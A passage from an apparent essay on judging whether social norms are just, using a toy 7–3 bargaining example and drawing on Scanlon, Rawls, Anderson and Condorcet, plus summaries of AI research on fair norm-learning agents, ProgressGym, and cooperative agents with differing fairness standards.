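Another approach, associated with T. M. Scanlon, is to test whether one could justify the norm to each person who has to live under it. A green can ask why she should get 3. Yellows can point to her tag, to custom or to what will happen if she refuses, but none of these is a reason why she *should* get less than they do. A yellow can complain about 5–5 because he would gain 2 under 7–3. But a green would lose the same 2 under 7–3 and end up with less than he does, so her complaint is at least as strong. The 7–3 split therefore fails the test because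 yellows have no good reason to offer greens for it. An evaluator who uses this standard needs information beyond the payoffs, such as who baked the cake. She also has to decide what counts as a good reason, and people disagree about that.

All four standards are impartial, in that their verdicts would be the same if greens and yellows swapped places, so none of them could support a yellow's belief that yellows in particular deserve more. But impartiality alone does not rule out the 7–3 norm, because a utilitarian who counts units of welfare would be equally content with 7–3 whichever group got the 7.

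### Comparing norms that do the same job

Evaluators can also mistake their own customs for universal standards, an error Thrasher (2018) wants to avoid in *Evaluating Bad Norms*. He asks why norms of revenge, honour killing and female genital mutilation seem authoritative to so many people when others find them cruel and wasteful. He rejects several standards and proposes a "comparative-functional" analysis that he intends to be testable. He concludes that norms are better or worse rather than simply good or bad.

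A comparison of this kind requires less agreement than a full theory of justice. Where there are no courts, for example, fear of revenge may deter murder. People who disagree about perfect justice may still agree on whether payments to the victim's family would deter it as well with fewer deaths. If nothing else would deter murder there, revenge, however ugly, may be the best available norm.

The 7–3 norm is a harder case for this approach because it prevents wasted bargains just as well as 5–5 does. We could add the requirement that a bargaining norm benefit both groups equally, but a yellow may reply that this is the kind of local ideal the test was supposed to avoid. Functional comparison is therefore most useful against norms that injure people to achieve something a gentler norm could provide.

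### Evaluators learned their standards too

The main objection to external evaluation is that evaluators learned their standards through the same kind of process that produced the norms. People pick up their ideas of fairness from parents, neighbours and teachers. Someone who condemns the 7–3 norm because it violates equal shares may only be judging one learned norm by another, and the debunking argument gives her reason to doubt both.

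But a learned standard need not depend on the norm being judged. A town may teach its children to use scales, and the children may then discover that the town's merchants give customers less than they paid for. The children have reason to doubt the scales only if the merchants also made them. An evaluator therefore needs a way to find out whether the norm she is judging has distorted her standard.

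One way is to compare her principles with her judgements about particular cases and adjust whichever seems less secure. Rawls called the state in which they fit together reflective equilibrium. This is a balance among one person's beliefs, not the equilibrium of a game. Suppose she starts with the principle that the best norm produces the largest total, which ranks a 7–3 split equal to a 5–5 split. She is sure that giving people less because of a tag is wrong, so she adds a principle against it. Then she remembers that in her own family the daughters cook and the sons do not, which had never bothered her. She can find no relevant difference between them, so she keeps the principle and changes her judgement about the family.

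Reflective equilibrium is good at exposing standards that people apply to some groups but not to others. It is less helpful if, as Street objected, nearly all of a person's starting judgements are contaminated. Anderson (2015), in *Moral bias and corrective practices*, criticises reflective equilibrium and other dominant methods of moral philosophy for neglecting how social power affects the beliefs people start with.

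Another check is whether standards with different origins agree. Suppose a standard condemns 90% of unjust norms but also 30% of just ones. An observer who starts with even odds that a norm is unjust should become 75% confident when the standard condemns it. If a second standard, equally accurate and independent of the first, also condemns the norm, she should become 90% confident. If the second standard only restates the first, she should stay at 75%.

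However, it is hard to show that the four standards that condemn the fractious state are independent, because they all treat people as equals and the philosophers who developed them read one another. A similar verdict from a tradition that had little contact with theirs would be stronger evidence. The standards also agree least on the choice between 7–3 and 5–5, which is where the greens most need their support.

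### Correction by the people a norm burdens

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks the best check on a norm comes from the people it burdens. In an interview, Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she says that moral principles are those "we can will together". What people can accept is partly an empirical matter, and philosophers are too few and unrepresentative to be well placed to know it. She also gives little weight to thought experiments, because people often deliberate carefully about a real decision and still regret it after living with the result. Imagined deliberation about a bizarre case, which nobody considers a real possibility, should be even less reliable.

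Power makes this worse because powerful people can impose rules on people who have little choice but to comply, and may then wrongly assume that everybody finds the rules acceptable. Anderson's example is Nicolas de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French opponent of slavery. He accepted that slavery violated people's rights, but he feared economic collapse and ruin for slaveholders. He therefore proposed a gradual emancipation that would have kept most people then being born into slavery enslaved for decades. Yet he thought women should get equal rights immediately, because their rights were being violated.

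Anderson concludes that bias affected Condorcet's reasoning. That is plausible, although he could have replied that he did not expect votes for women to wreck the economy. Her argument also shows that the philosophers' method has some value, because she exposes the bias by finding that two of his judgements don't fit together.

Comparing judgements was not enough to change the minds of slaveholders, who claimed that enslaved people were content and better off than wage workers in the North. Anderson points out that enslaved people steadily escaped to the North, while there was no similar movement of free workers going south to be enslaved. Enslaved people who stayed also resisted by leaving plantations without a pass, breaking tools, and killing and eating their owners' pigs. She argues that with each of these acts, the person in effect declared that they did not accept the system.

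Anderson calls such resistance, together with protest and public complaint, contention. It works partly by disruption. According to Anderson, southern defenders of segregation were willing to talk indefinitely and gave way only when boycotts, strikes and marches made ordinary business impossible. She compares contention to blinding in medical trials, which protects researchers from their own wishful thinking. She says that conclusions that have been through such a correction deserve more confidence but are not necessarily true.

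Contention can continue after a reform. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) describes how Haiti, Jamaica and the United States experimented with systems of free labour after slavery. Formerly enslaved people disputed the terms on offer, and she considers these disputes critical to how their societies came to understand free labour. She claims more generally that people are more likely to correct systematic moral biases when everyone affected can help design such experiments and interpret the results.

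The evidence for this argument is rather narrow, since it comes mostly from slavery and its aftermath in the Americas. The British campaign against the slave trade relied heavily on people who had never been enslaved. Many countries also have laws to protect animals and small children, who cannot organise. Sympathy and argument can therefore correct some moral mistakes without resistance from the victims.

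People with bad causes can protest too. White southerners organised against desegregation, and leaders have come to power by telling a majority that a minority was oppressing it. Honest argument at least tends somewhat to favour the truth, because false claims are usually harder to defend. Anderson can reply that only contention from below corrects the bias of power. But an evaluator then has to judge who is below, and protesters often disagree about that.

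The idea of principles that everyone can will together faces a further difficulty, because slaveholders refused to accept abolition. If every refusal counted equally, theirs would have been a reason to keep slavery. Anderson therefore has to discount refusals that come from privilege. This is sensible, but contention cannot justify it. The reason has to come from something like justifiability to each person, by which being enslaved is grounds for a far stronger complaint than losing one's slaves.

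Contention is therefore most valuable as evidence about what a norm does to people. The stream of fugitives refuted a claim about how enslaved people felt, a subject on which slaveholders had presented themselves as experts. Silence is much weaker evidence that a norm burdens nobody, because people may be silent only out of fear.

### When more evaluators help

In 1785, Condorcet also proved a theorem that explains why adding evaluators can improve a verdict. Suppose each evaluator is right 60% of the time about whether a norm is just, and their mistakes are independent. The majority of a panel of five will be right about 68% of the time, and that of a panel of 101 about 98%.

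Shared blind spots limit this improvement. Suppose instead that the whole panel shares a blind spot that affects 30% of questions. Each evaluator is right 20% of the time on those questions and 80% of the time on the rest, which makes her right about 62% of the time overall. A very large panel that decides by majority is right about 70% of the time. But the panel gets nearly every question in the blind spot wrong, because the majority outvotes the few people who notice the problem, whereas a single evaluator would get a fifth of those questions right.

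Adding evaluators is therefore most useful when they are likely to make different mistakes. Adding yellows from ten towns will not help much if yellows take 7 in all of them. *Resisting Empathy Bias with Pragmatist Ethics* (Kidder, 2019) discusses evidence that people find it harder to empathise with someone merely because they see them as a member of an out-group. If yellows and greens feel too little for each other, putting both on the panel may offset the two biases, but it will not help a third group that has no members there. Kidder argues that moral inquiry should include a deliberate effort to empathise with others, which could help a panel consider people who are absent.

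Evaluators also have to share what they know, unlike the gossip groups in Kessinger and colleagues' model. A mixed panel can fail to do this if its members only vote, or if a green member who depends on yellows for work is afraid to disagree with them.

### Building a standard into learning agents

Researchers have tried to give artificial agents a standard independent of the behaviour around them. Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, argue that agents who learn norms only by observing a society risk copying its injustices, because what people do does not prove what they ought to do. Their RAWL·E agents use maximin, a principle that favours raising the lowest level of well-being in a society. After each action, an agent checks everyone's well-being. It receives a reward of 0.4 if the action raised the lowest level,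 and loses 0.4 if it could have raised that level but did something else.

Four agents live on a grid, where they can collect berries, eat them or throw them to one another. In one scenario, tall agents can see only the berries in trees and short agents only those on the ground. In the other, each agent has its own allotment, and some allotments grow more berries than others. Woodgate and colleagues compared the Rawlsian agents with ordinary learning agents, which also received a reward for throwing berries but did not take into account who was worst off. They ran each simulation 2,000 times, for up to 50 steps each time. The table shows average results for the allotments, where well-being is an estimate of how long an agent can survive on its health and the berries it carries.

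| | Ordinary agents | Rawlsian agents |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of well-being (0 is perfect equality) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 |
| Steps survived | 47.36 | 48.19 |

Rawlsian agents more often used norms such as throwing a berry when they were healthy, had berries to spare and saw a neighbour doing badly. The differences in the other scenario were in the same direction but smaller. The differences in the fewest and total berries eaten were not statistically significant, and the gain in survival was negligible.

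The rise in the lowest well-being mainly confirms that the method works, since the agents received rewards for raising it. The rise in total well-being is more interesting, because helping the worst off might have left less for everyone else. But the agents could see how well everyone was doing, which people seldom can, and the researchers had chosen the standard for them. Woodgate and colleagues acknowledge that ethical principles can conflict and suggest giving agents several.

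The same reward would not move greens and yellows away from the 7–3 norm. If a yellow asks for only 5, the green still gets 3, because she asked for only 3. If a green asks for 5, both get nothing. Neither can raise the smaller share by acting alone, so the maximin reward gives neither a reason to change. The berry world is easier because an agent there can help a neighbour on its own, by throwing a berry. A population of agents who all care about the worst off may therefore keep a norm that is unjust by the maximin standard, unless they can coordinate a change.

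In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked to history rather than a moral theory for guidance. They worried that language models trained on present-day preferences could reinforce present-day moral mistakes until societies could no longer correct them. They proposed that AI systems learn how human values have changed and help the change continue. To make this possible, they collected texts from 1221 to 2022 and used them to train a pair of language models for each of nine centuries, as stand-ins for the people of that time. A set of 5,104 questions measures each model's values on 19 dimensions, such as fairness, loyalty and respect for authority.

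ProgressGym tests AI systems on three challenges: keeping up with values as they change from century to century, anticipating the values of later centuries, and interacting with a simulated population whose values respond to what the system tells it. In the last two challenges, the score measures progress by similarity to the values of later centuries, with more weight on centuries further in the future.

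This standard is external to the norms of any one century, but not to the process that produced them. If a later century had become crueller, a system that anticipated the cruelty would score well. The standard also reflects a particular history, since more than 99% of the documents are in English and legal documents make up about two-thirds of the text. The historical models all began as modern language models, so the thirteenth-century one may have kept some twenty-first-century values. ProgressGym could still be useful for studying how values change, but calling the change progress requires a standard that the texts do not provide.

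### Choosing a standard is a bargaining problem

If greens and yellows are alike in every relevant way, equal division is an obvious compromise. But impartial standards can support different norms when the groups differ. Suppose each unit of the resource is worth twice as much to a yellow as to a green, perhaps because yellows are ill and the resource is medicine.

| Norm | Greens' welfare | Yellows' welfare | Total | Lower of the two | Product |
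|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellows 7, greens 3 | 3 | 14 | **17** | 3 | 42 |
| Both 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 5 | **50** |
| Greens 7, yellows 3 | 7 | 6 | 13 | **6** | 42 |

A utilitarian would give yellows 7. Maximin would give greens 7, because greens get less out of each unit. Nash's bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, would give each side 5. Yellows therefore have reason to persuade everyone to be utilitarian, greens have reason to persuade everyone to adopt maximin, and both can honestly say that their standard is impartial.

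*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when artificial agents learn different standards before they meet. For example, two companies might separately train negotiating agents, each with its own idea of a fair deal. In one test game, two agents gain only if they choose the same option. One option gives the higher total payoff, and the other gives more to the worse-off agent. In another game, the agents collect coins on a grid. Some coins require both agents to act together but benefit one more than the other, while the rest are for one agent alone. The total payoff is highest if they always take the shared coins, but an agent that dislikes inequality will want the disadvantaged agent to sometimes take a coin of its own.

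The agents cooperated well in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, which have only one obvious way to cooperate, even if they had trained separately. In the bargaining games, separately trained agents did slightly worse if they shared a standard and much worse if they did not. In the coin game, agents sometimes mistook a different standard for cheating. When an agent took its own coin to make the payoffs more equal, a partner that aimed for the highest total payoff treated this as defection and punished it.

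Stastny and colleagues then built agents that accept several standards. Each agent checks whether its partner is following a different standard. If so, it picks again from the standards it accepts, and it punishes only real defection. In the simpler game, these agents failed to coordinate only when they had no standard in common. But a flexible agent that meets a stubborn one ends up following the stubborn agent's standard. Open-mindedness therefore reduces conflict but can be exploited, much as a committed minority can exploit other people's willingness to conform. The agents knew each other's payoffs, so they could not exaggerate their needs, whereas people who argue about fairness often can.

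### Can people live together without agreeing?

Many philosophers and AI researchers hope that such disagreements would disappear if everyone had enough information, time and freedom from bias. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, call this assumption the Axiom of Rational Convergence and regard it as optional and doubtful. Some disagreements persist even among people with plenty of education and time to think. People also learn different norms for what counts as a good argument. One community trusts experiments, another sacred texts and another its elders. People in different communities may therefore reach different reflective equilibria, even if nobody makes a mistake.

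Leibo and colleagues take the image of a quilt from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing many different pieces together. In their view, societies hold together through courts, legislatures, conventions and habits of compromise, which people can accept without sharing one another's values. They want AI systems to fit into this arrangement and propose four principles. Systems should have a good deal of information about the setting they are used in, and communities should be able to adapt them to local norms within wider limits. Systems should also keep learning from approval and disapproval, and many overlapping bodies should share authority over them.

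This is a good answer to the problem Stastny and colleagues found. Agents who disagree about fairness can accept a procedure for settling their disputes while each still thinks the other is wrong. The approach also guards against an evaluator who is so sure of her standard that she forces it on everyone else.

But lasting disagreement does not rule out a correct standard. Real people have never argued under ideal conditions, so their failure to agree is only weak evidence about whether ideal reasoners would agree. Leibo and colleagues largely accept this, since they present rejecting convergence as a choice of starting point and think the question needs empirical study. External evaluation does not depend on whether ideal reasoners would agree, because a norm can be unjust even if some of its defenders would never admit it, however long the discussion lasted.

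Peaceful coexistence is also too weak a standard to protect the greens, because the 7–3 norm lets the two groups live together and prevents fights fairly well. If yellows control the local community, letting communities shape their own rules will preserve the norm. Leibo and colleagues allow for wider limits on what communities may do, and they defend condemnations of extreme acts such as war crimes as practical principles for protecting pluralism. But the 7–3 norm is far less extreme than a war crime, so greens would need stricter limits. Dividing authority among several bodies may help them more, because a green whose complaint fails before a court of yellows could take it to a court that yellows do not control.
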